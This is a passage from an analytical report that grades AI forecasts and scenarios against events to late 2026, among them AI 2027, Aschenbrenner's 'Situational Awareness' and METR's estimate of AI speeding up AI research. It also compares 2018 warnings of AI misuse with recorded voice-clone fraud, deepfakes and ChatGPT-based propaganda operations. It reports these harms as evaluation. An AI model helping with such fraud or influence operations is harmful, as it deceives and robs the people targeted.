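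The panel's forecasts of time horizons became outdated even faster. A model's time horizon, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, is the length of software task, in human expert working time, that the model completes successfully 80% of the time. When the panel's eighth survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Part of the error came from the starting point, because 1.5 hours was the best result METR had published, not necessarily the best an existing model could achieve.

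The same survey's longer forecasts have not yet resolved. The median superforecaster expected a time horizon of eight hours in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the public in 2037. Experts also gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at almost all desk work at a reasonable cost. If that happens, they gave a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, their overall even-odds date falls between those two years, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8).

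Many panellists raised their estimates of AI's importance between 2025 and 2026. On a ten-point scale of a technology's effect on society, the superforecasters' average forecast for 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose by a smaller amount, from 7.86 to 8.06.

The ninth survey, in May and June 2026, dealt mainly with risks, and most of its questions will take years to settle. On one of them, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the suspension doesn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. That distinction would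 probably matter little to a reader who wants to know whether governments will intervene.

### Todd's ranking of forecasters

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared many of these forecasts with events up to October. Todd cofounded 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with risks from AI. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

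Todd includes his own errors. In 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most LEAP participants expected. The score had reached 94% by September. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. But his forecast that the leading AI companies would have a combined revenue of $225 billion at the end of 2026 may be too high. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by then, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

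He gives two reasons for his low forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had put his numbers about halfway between the new trend and the old one. He had also thought of benchmark scores as growing by a fixed number of points. At low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and two more doublings lead to 16%, while someone who adds two points each time expects only 8%.

The evidence that everyone underestimated benchmarks and revenue is strong, but Todd's ranking of the groups is less certain. Superforecasters did much worse than experts on AI in the 2022 tournament, but the two groups gave similar answers to most LEAP questions. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected slightly faster progress on time horizons than the experts did. AI researchers also made one of the largest errors, a median forecast of 2054 for a famous proof, although nobody asked superforecasters that question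 in the same words.

Todd's praise of company leaders depends on whether one measures lateness in years or as a ratio. He suggests that a reader who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. A delay of up to a year is small compared with an error of 28 years. But an event that takes 18 months instead of six takes three times as long as predicted, and at that ratio an event forecast to take ten years would take 30.

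Graders who hold forecasts to their deadlines are harsher. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small scorecard, had settled five well-known predictions by September, and only the one about a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal was right. The four failures include predictions by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code, by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks "the loudest public predictions", so its 20% success rate doesn't represent what company leaders usually say. Todd's favourable examples are also unrepresentative if he remembered them because they came true. He notes that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics, and that the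 AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

The scenario AI 2027 overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. Todd also points out that most forecasters, including him, were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by now, though use of AI at work slightly exceeded the panel's forecast. An earlier review, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, found that all five groups of forecasters it considered had shortened their timelines, and judged none of the groups especially reliable.

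### Do benchmarks test the first pattern?

Benchmarks measure capability, but often not the kind that people call dramatic. Tournament organisers like them because a computer can grade them, which avoids disputes over the result. Epoch AI warns that RE-Bench tasks are clean and give quick feedback, whereas a real AI research project may involve millions of lines of code and many jobs running at once. A forecaster could therefore underestimate every benchmark score and still overestimate how useful the models will be to a company.

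Because scores are percentages, a forecast can also miss by much more in one direction than the other. If the best score is 2% and someone forecasts 14%, the forecast can be at most 12 points too high, because the best score cannot fall, but up to 86 points too low. When AI has nearly mastered a test, forecasts have little room to be too low, and the one clear overestimate in the AI Digest survey was on the benchmark with the highest starting score. Organisers tend to prefer tests that are still hard, because a nearly solved test makes a dull question. Counting how many forecasts were too low is therefore safer than averaging the size of the errors.

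The choice of subject also affects whether forecasts turn out too optimistic or too pessimistic. Most of the recent questions concern software and mathematics, in which AI has improved very quickly. The 2016 list also included doing laundry, building Lego sets and beating people in a five-kilometre race. In 2023 Alexander listed all three as unachieved, and the forecast date for laundry had already passed. Forecasts in a survey devoted to household robots might have been too optimistic, as older technology forecasts were.

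A survey's answer options can limit what respondents can express. LEAP asked participants to choose among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that there was no "none of these" option, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario still had to pick one of the three. The institute had also reported the answers as probabilities, although it had asked what share of the panel would later say that each scenario matched events best. It corrected the wording, as a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records. The average expert thought that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario, which is not the same as a 23% chance that it will happen.

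The Olympiad and Millennium results are better tests of the first pattern than benchmark percentages because both were striking achievements that forecasters had considered in advance. Researchers had placed the Millennium result about three decades away. The two results are clear evidence that forecasters don't always overestimate dramatic capabilities. Simon's and Good's forecasts did overestimate them, so the direction of the error has changed within a single field.

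The recent misses count for more if they are independent of one another. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' probabilities would imply about 2 in 1,000. Either figure would make the forecasters look extremely overconfident. But the same language models, or closely related ones, produced all four results. If progress fast enough for the hardest outcome always brought the other three as well, the joint chance would equal the lowest single probability, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The actual joint chance lies between these extremes. Scores on the AI Digest benchmarks also tend to rise together, and a model that does well on several of them is usually strong in general. Dozens of forecasts that were too low may therefore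 reflect only a few separate mistakes, mainly not expecting language models to keep improving so quickly.

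## AI scenarios graded against events

An AI scenario contains connected claims about machines, customers and governments, and each kind can be checked separately. Three scenarios are detailed enough for this. Daniel Kokotajlo posted "What 2026 Looks Like" on the forum LessWrong in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027* in 2025. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain from mid-2025 to the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything, by the end of 2027.

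The claims whose target dates have passed were made at most five years in advance, so none is a long-range forecast in the sense used in the older audits.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo described each year from 2022 to 2026. The table sorts some of the main claims by kind and gives the signed timing error, in years, for those that have one.

| Kind | Claim | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
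| Capability | In 2025 AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as experts | Meta's Cicero finished in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022 | −3 |
| Capability | In 2025 developers get better answers by letting models run longer | OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before answering, in September 2024 | −1 |
| Cost | In 2023 the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train | GPT-4 came out that year and cost over $100 million | about 0 |
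| Everyday use | In 2022 people pay for chatbots because they are fun | ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and a paid version followed in February 2023 | 0 to +1 |
| Adoption | In 2024 chatbots have won most of their likely users and growth slows | ChatGPT went from 100 million weekly users in late 2023 to 300 million a year later | wrong |
| Politics | In 2024 the United States and China fight over chips with export controls | The United States imposed sweeping controls in October 2022 | −2 |

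Kokotajlo mostly expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did. He also expected too little adoption, because he thought the excitement would fade in 2024 and return in 2026. He was closer on the economy, writing that AI products would not yet have sped up world economic growth by 2026. He gave AI companions and game partners more prominence than programming, which became the first big business use. The claim about cost concerns what companies pay to train a model. The scenario barely covers the price customers pay, so it hardly tests whether forecasters underestimate how cheap a technology will become.

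Most of the published verdicts come from people with an interest in the result. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that the 2021 scenario got many things wrong but call it surprisingly successful overall. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the 2021 scenario's date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". Jonny Spicer, who tested automated grading on Asimov's predictions, had no part in either scenario. He checked the 2021 scenario's claims for 2022 to 2024 individually in early 2025 and also found the results impressive.

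OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post. People still read the scenario because so much of it came true, and nobody has collected the other AI scenarios that bloggers wrote in 2021. Its record therefore doesn't show how often such scenarios are accurate.

### "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner's argument rests on a trend in what he called effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. He estimated that each factor was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 times. Together they gave

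3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10 times a year,

or about 10,000 times in four years. He allowed for more and for less, with a best guess of 100,000 times by the end of 2027. A jump of roughly that size had separated GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, from GPT-4, which he compared to a bright high school student. He therefore found it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

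A retrospective posted on LessWrong in June 2025 checked these growth rates against public data and found that most held up. This supports the argument's inputs, but it can't confirm that ten thousand times more effective compute would produce a machine that does a researcher's job, because the comparison with schoolchildren is loose.

His capability claims with early deadlines did well. He expected models to master GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, within a generation or two, and OpenAI's o1 outscored human experts on it three months later. He also expected models to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. Most graders would now mark that claim correct, but it is vague enough that some would have done so in 2024.

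His revenue forecasts were slightly too high, each reaching its target a matter of months too early. OpenAI's revenue had been doubling every six months, and he projected that it would reach $10 billion a year by late 2024 or early 2025. It reached that level around June 2025. Assuming the same growth continued, he expected a large technology company to earn $100 billion a year from AI by about mid-2026. OpenAI and Anthropic passed that level in July 2026, but only combined.

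It is too early to grade Aschenbrenner's boldest claims. He expected that by 2027 a company could take on AI like a new remote employee, and that some form of government-run project to build advanced AI would exist by 2027 or 2028. In December 2026 the leading American developers were still private companies. He has also started an investment fund based on his views, so he has an incentive to be right and to persuade others that he is.

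### How fast reality is moving through *AI 2027*

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027* by asking how fast events were moving through the story. Their pace multiplier is 1 if reality keeps up with the scenario and 0.5 if everything takes twice as long. For an event with a date, one can calculate it as

pace = months the scenario allowed ÷ months the event took.

One of the graded items is the value of the leading company. When the scenario appeared in early April 2025, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, two to three months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months. Its valuation therefore grew at 33 to 50% of the scenario's pace, depending on the exact date in June. The grading used 44%, according to a comment by Eli Lifland on the blog Second Thoughts.

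If a target is still unmet, a grader can compare the gains instead. *AI 2027* expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, the software-fixing benchmark, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%. On a straight line, progress was

(74.5 − 72) ÷ (85 − 72) ≈ 0.19,

or about a fifth of what the scenario expected.

The overall figure depends on how one averages such results. The mean of all 15 predictions was 75% and the median was 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought equal weighting gave computing power too much weight, since most of their uncertainty is about what a given amount of it can achieve. They grouped the predictions into categories before averaging, got results between 58 and 66%, and reported about 65%.

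The estimate rose to about 75% in July. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put it at 70 to 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. The increase came partly from continued revenue growth and from company valuations catching up. But they had also dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because these were old, and the dropped benchmarks included SWE-bench, one of the worst results. The February and August estimates therefore cover different predictions, so the difference between them is an unreliable measure of how much progress sped up.

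The average hides a wide spread. The authors themselves supplied all the grades in this table.

| Kind | Claim in *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Capability | AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 | Well behind in February 2026 |
| Cost | The best agents of 2025 cost hundreds of dollars a month | Broadly accurate |
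| Adoption | The leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Adoption | AI agents that act as personal assistants struggle to win users in 2025 | Correct |
| Everyday use | Programmers send coding agents instructions through workplace chat | Agents spread, but mostly not through chat |
| Politics | China begins to merge its AI companies into one national effort by mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
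| Public reaction | More Americans name AI as a top problem | No rise in the survey, the largest miss |

Some of the correct claims were easy to get right. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that the scenario's description of how companies train models to follow a written set of rules was already true when they published it. The scenario wrongly put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The actual lead in early 2026 was closer to zero to two months.

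The wrong prediction about public reaction led to an argument about what to measure. Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought AI had clearly become a bigger public issue, despite the survey, and wondered whether they had chosen the wrong question. A reader replied that their impression came from the kind of people they meet, and that the survey deserved more trust. Kokotajlo's group agreed that this was right for anyone with no other evidence. They also considered leaving the item out of the pace calculation, since AI systems don't improve more slowly when voters ignore them. That is a sensible reason to exclude it from a forecast of capability, but not from a grade of the scenario, which also made claims about society.

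Several claims about late 2026 can be graded at the end of December. In *AI 2027*, the stock market rises 30% over the year, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington, and OpenBrain releases a model ten times cheaper than its predecessor. An auditor can look up the first two, but the grade for the third depends on which two real models the auditor compares. In the scenario, the Department of Defense also begins contracting directly with the leading company in late 2026. The department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, about a year and a half earlier.

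### From a pace to a date

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the pace to revise the scenario's dates. They divide the time from publication to each event by the multiplier:

new date = April 2025 + (months in the scenario ÷ pace).

In the story, AI takes over programming around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence arrives around the end of that year, after about 33 months. The formula gives these dates:

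| Pace | AI takes over programming | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | mid-2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | spring 2028 |

The method assumes that events follow the scenario at a uniformly slower pace. The authors already had reasons to doubt this in February, because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. After adjusting for that, they put the period at mid-2028 to mid-2030. A scenario in which AI speeds up its own development is also sensitive to small early differences, so the error may not stay proportional.

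Their own forecasts, which also draw on other evidence, moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's median for AI that could outperform the best programmers was 2030. By the beginning of 2026, his median for even a slightly easier milestone, the Automated Coder, was early 2032. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The medians for this milestone then moved as follows, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and the August update.

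| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The change in April came mainly from progress in AI programming. New models could complete longer tasks, and the authors shortened their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one.

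Forecasters should revise their dates in response to such evidence, but large revisions show how uncertain the dates are. In August, Lifland's 10th to 90th percentile range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030. Their 90th percentile dates were forty years apart, although they had written the same scenario and used the same model.

### Marcus, the graph and the weights

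The AI critic Gary Marcus objected in May 2025 that too many things have to go right in *AI 2027*. He compared the scenario to eight lottery tickets that all have to win. Giving each a 5% chance, and assuming that they were independent, he got

0.05^8 ≈ 0.00000000004,

or about 4 in 100 billion. Like the stages in Silver's forecast about Trump, however, the tickets are not independent, since a company whose AI is unusually good at programming is also more likely to have AI that speeds up research. The 5% was an illustration too, and the result is extremely sensitive to it: at 50% each, the same formula gives 1 in 256. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their story as "one of many possible futures", so they don't expect every step to happen as written either. Marcus has a better case when he complains that vivid storytelling makes the argument look stronger than it is, which is what the experiments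 on detailed stories would lead one to expect.

A more technical criticism came from a physicist who blogs as titotal. The forecasting model behind the scenario gave a lot of weight to the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is

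5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 50 months, whether it starts at one second or one hour. This result depends mostly on the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last, and there was little evidence for it. titotal also found that a graph the authors had shared did not match their model.

The authors accepted that the graph was wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that the actual time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a correct curve for the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken one. The model was almost exactly right on this measure, but a reader relying on the graph would conclude that AI was well behind schedule. In August Lifland and colleagues conceded that people disagree strongly about the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last, and that this choice can change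 the forecast enormously. They added two other methods, based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and all three gave similar dates. Since they chose the inputs for each method, this agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be.

The commentary on Second Thoughts argued that the headline figure gave weight to the wrong things. It considered how much AI speeds up AI research the most important part of *AI 2027*, because everything in 2027 follows from that, but the authors had graded this item at only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the low grade came mostly from a mistake about the starting point. The AI Futures Project explained that when they wrote the scenario, they had not yet seen METR's experiment in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them.

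An example with invented numbers shows how much a wrong starting point matters. Suppose forecasters think AI already makes research 1.3 times as fast and expect 1.6 a year later. In fact it starts at 1.1 and rises to 1.35. Measured from the mistaken start, the gain is 0.05 out of an expected 0.3, or 17% of the predicted pace. Measured from the true start, it is 0.25 out of 0.3, or 83%. Both figures are useful, the first for showing how far reality is behind the predicted level and the second for showing how fast it is moving. Second Thoughts corrected its text after this exchange, but its point about weights stands, because an average that counts revenue and research speed equally is little help in judging whether the story's main mechanism is working.

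### Who should grade, and against which date?

Authors who grade their own forecasts make many small choices. In spring 2026, Lifland considered AI company valuations about on trend with the scenario's $1 trillion figure for April, based on prices from markets where investors trade shares in private companies. A reader preferred the last official figures, which were $852 billion for OpenAI and about $388 billion for Anthropic.

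The few outside checks were no harsher than the self-grading, though. In the autumn of 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* found events only about a month behind the scenario. It concluded that every prediction for August had essentially come true by the end of September, although the SWE-bench prediction had clearly failed by then. Since August was only five months after publication, a one-month delay means a pace of about 83% of the one predicted. A reader of the February grading asked ChatGPT for its own estimate in March and got 70%, though the model may have found the published 65%. Self-grading therefore doesn't seem to have made *AI 2027* look much better than outsiders thought it was. Kurzweil, by comparison, graded himself about twice as high as volunteers did.

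Many critics mistook 2027, which Kokotajlo and colleagues considered the most likely year, for their median. The group added a note in November 2025 to correct this. One co-author, commenting on *My AI predictions for 2027*, put the scenario at about the 80th percentile of speed, meaning he had thought there was about an 80% chance of slower progress. On that view, slower progress than the scenario described was the expected result, so the shortfall is not evidence of a mistake.

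This reply is fair about the date, but the original text made the misunderstanding likely. It called the scenario "our best guess" and described AI's improvement over the course of 2027 as "roughly our median guess". The second phrase referred to the speed of events once 2027 began, but a reader could easily take it to cover the year as well. The note appeared more than seven months after publication.

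The story may also have been too fast because they wrote it one period at a time, each time asking what would come next. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each most likely takes two months but takes three on average, because a step can run late by much more than it can finish early. A writer who always picks the most likely duration finishes the story in 20 months. The real events take 30 months on average, or 67% of the story's pace, even though the writer judged every step correctly. This can't fully explain the 65%, since some of the misses were in scores rather than delays, but it would bias any scenario written this way toward being too fast.

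### The research speed-up in November 2026

AI R&D acceleration, the measure that had lagged furthest behind, appeared to move ahead in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees, and concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

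Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). By their estimate, the *AI 2027* scenario reaches that level five months later. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. If they are right, the people who overestimated progress in 2025 were underestimating it by the summer of 2026. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

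The estimate is much less certain than the change of mind suggests. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. METR adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its team found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central conclusion.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, also pointed out that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, and this could explain much of the acceleration. Tadepalli also distrusted polls in which Anthropic staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI. He calculated that even a speed-up of seven times would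 mean the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep the best AI instead of an older model, the median answer was 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their computing power. He calculated that this implied the researchers worked about 1.3 times as fast, and that overall progress was only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

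*AI 2027* is either behind or ahead on its most important claim, depending on whether 1.1 or 1.7 is the better estimate. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) took a position between the two, agreeing that forecasts should move earlier but putting the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%. He also thought that many people were only now making changes they should have made months before. Whichever estimate is right, one pace multiplier can no longer describe the whole scenario, because China's national project had not begun and the survey measure of public concern had not changed, while the research speed-up may have been five months early.

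### What these scenarios lack

In early 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed the whole field for RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found that forecasters of human-level AI have no settled forecasts against which to measure their calibration, and that hardly anyone tests the field's influential models independently. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft under the direction of its human authors, who checked and revised it.

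The first gap applies to the central claims of all three scenarios. Many of their intermediate claims have come due, but none of the writers has a track record of predicting the arrival of human-level AI. Someone could be right about revenue and benchmarks for years and still be wrong about human-level AI. The blogger titotal showed the value of the second kind of work by finding, within a few months, a mismatch between a famous forecast's graph and its model. More than one hundred people had given feedback on the forecast before publication, but this had not prevented the mismatch.

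Sarma and colleagues want planners to treat such scenarios like a possible war over Taiwan, as something plausible and serious to prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. They recommend naming in advance the events that should change a plan, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own. They also ask for conditional forecasts that show how the predicted date would change under different policies. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which companies race ahead and one in which they slow down, but gives no probability for either.

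In August, the authors made their forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. This clarifies what the dates mean but makes the forecasts harder to grade, because a missed date will no longer count against the forecast if governments or companies deliberately slow development.

### The four patterns in three texts

The first two texts give little support to the idea that forecasters overestimate dramatic capabilities. In 2021, Kokotajlo forecast expert-level Diplomacy play three years later than it happened, and the early capabilities Aschenbrenner predicted arrived on time. *AI 2027* fits the pattern better, since benchmarks and research both lagged behind its forecasts in 2025. Its error was still small compared with Simon's thirty-year error on chess, and Todd found that most other forecasters of the same period had expected too little progress.

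Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario clearly underestimated AI adoption. *AI 2027* slightly underestimated revenue, and Aschenbrenner slightly overestimated it. The scenarios also show why adoption needs more than one measure. *AI 2027* correctly predicted that companies would spend heavily on AI while few people would use agents for ordinary errands.

Predictions about prices and everyday uses are hard to grade because the scenario writers made so few. Most of their cost figures are for building a model or a data centre. The omission could be a sign that they find prices and ordinary uses dull, but leaving out a price is a different error from predicting one that is too high. The political predictions were wrong in both directions. In 2021, Kokotajlo predicted export controls two years too late, and in 2025, he and his co-authors predicted Chinese consolidation too early.

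The 2021 scenario shows that detailed AI scenarios do not always predict too much too soon, but three texts can't establish how often they do, especially since the three are not independent. Kokotajlo wrote two of them, all the lead writers had worked at OpenAI or soon would, and Aschenbrenner and the *AI 2027* team extended many of the same trends. If those trends had stopped in 2024, both later scenarios would have failed.

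## Predicted harms from AI compared with recorded harms

The worst harms in scenarios such as AI 2027 are still in the future, so nobody can check them yet, but some older warnings about AI can now be checked. A warning usually claims that a technology can do a certain kind of harm, that people will use it that way, and that the damage will be serious. Several well-known warnings were right about the first two but, so far, wrong about the size of the damage.

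### Warnings from 2018

In February 2018, Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues from universities, OpenAI and other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on how criminals, terrorists and governments might abuse AI. They considered only technologies that already existed, at least as demonstrations, or were plausible within five years, that is, by early 2023. They wrote that their example scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts". An auditor can check which scenarios have happened, but can't measure calibration because the report gives no probabilities.

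| Example from 2018 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Criminals imitate a real person's voice | In 2019 fraudsters took about €220,000 from a British energy company with what its insurer believed was an AI copy of a boss's voice |
| Fake videos show leaders making inflammatory statements | In March 2022 a crude fake showed Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender |
| A chatbot "eventually" poses as someone else in a video chat | In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues, though people ran the fraud, not a chatbot |
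| Ransomware that AI supplies with new exploits infects hundreds of millions of devices | No known case on that scale |
| A cleaning robot with a hidden bomb kills a finance minister | No known case |

The examples about deception have largely come true, two of them before the deadline, while the most dramatic ones haven't happened. The examples rested on a more general claim that AI would lower the cost of attacks that normally take skilled labour. In spear phishing, for instance, a criminal researches one victim and writes a message to suit them. Ordinary phishing sends everyone the same message, which fools few people but costs almost nothing. Software that does the research and the writing would let criminals send convincing messages in huge numbers. The claim therefore predicted low cost and wide use, which forecasters supposedly neglect.

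Brundage and colleagues also cited a survey at Black Hat, a computer security conference, in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. Nobody can grade this forecast properly, because the victim of a phishing email seldom knows whether a person, a simple script or a language model wrote it.

### Holding back GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but released only a small version. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. Critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

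*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, lists several tools that people wrongly expected to cause a wave of misinformation. These include GPT-2 and the far more powerful LLaMA, which Meta released in 2023.

That is a fair grade for GPT-2, whose longer texts often stopped making sense. But OpenAI had called the delay an experiment and admitted that it might be the wrong decision, so the delay was a precaution rather than a forecast of disaster. It also helps to judge GPT-2 separately from language models as a class, as Elton did for the Picturephone, because people now use later models for every purpose on OpenAI's list. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that OpenAI has been reporting since 2024 on propaganda operations that used ChatGPT and were run from Russia,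 China and Iran. Many of these had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. In OpenAI's first report, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. OpenAI may miss the best-hidden operations, so this is only moderate evidence that all such operations fail.

### The 2024 elections

In January 2024, with elections due in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and warned that AI was amplifying them. Wired magazine collected 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections, and Kapoor and Narayanan used all of them to test such fears.

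In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a copy of his own voice to read out messages he had typed. Another four cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, and the remaining 35 were attempts to mislead people about politics. They estimated that making something similar to each deceptive item without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

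The best-known case was a phone call in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact, the man who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. AI may have made this fake a hundred times cheaper, but hardly anyone did the same. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is because making a fake was always easier than getting it to voters and convincing them, since people mostly believe fakes that match what they already think. They cite a count by the News Literacy Project in which fakes made without AI were seven times as common as those made with it.

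Wired could list only cases that somebody noticed, so it probably missed fakes shared in private messages. But other counts are similarly small. The German Marshall Fund, a research organisation, listed 133 election deepfakes over a somewhat longer period, and VICE (2024) reports that the Alan Turing Institute found just 27 AI-generated items that went viral during the European elections. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted before 2024 that there would be no flood of AI misinformation. That prediction improved their record as forecasters, but it also gave them a stake in the result.

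Even a small number of fakes could have done harm. Daniel Schiff, a policy researcher whom PolitiFact interviewed, thought that deepfakes had been quite effective at making partisans dislike the other side, an effect that wouldn't show up in an election result.

### Persuasion in experiments and in elections

American campaigns used far more AI in the 2026 midterm elections than in 2024. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) counted at least 164 AI-generated or AI-enhanced ads by early September. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) put spending at $137 million by late October and reported that over 70% of the videos did not disclose their use of AI. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the final figure at $187 million. That is more than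 3,000 times the 2024 total, which implies at most about $60,000 in 2024. Anyone who extended the 2024 trend would have badly underestimated adoption.

The effect on voters is much harder to see. Republican-affiliated groups placed about 90% of the ads, and the Republicans lost heavily. Tadepalli argues that if AI ads had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons, ads that ran for months would have influenced the polls too, and the Republicans might have lost by more without them.

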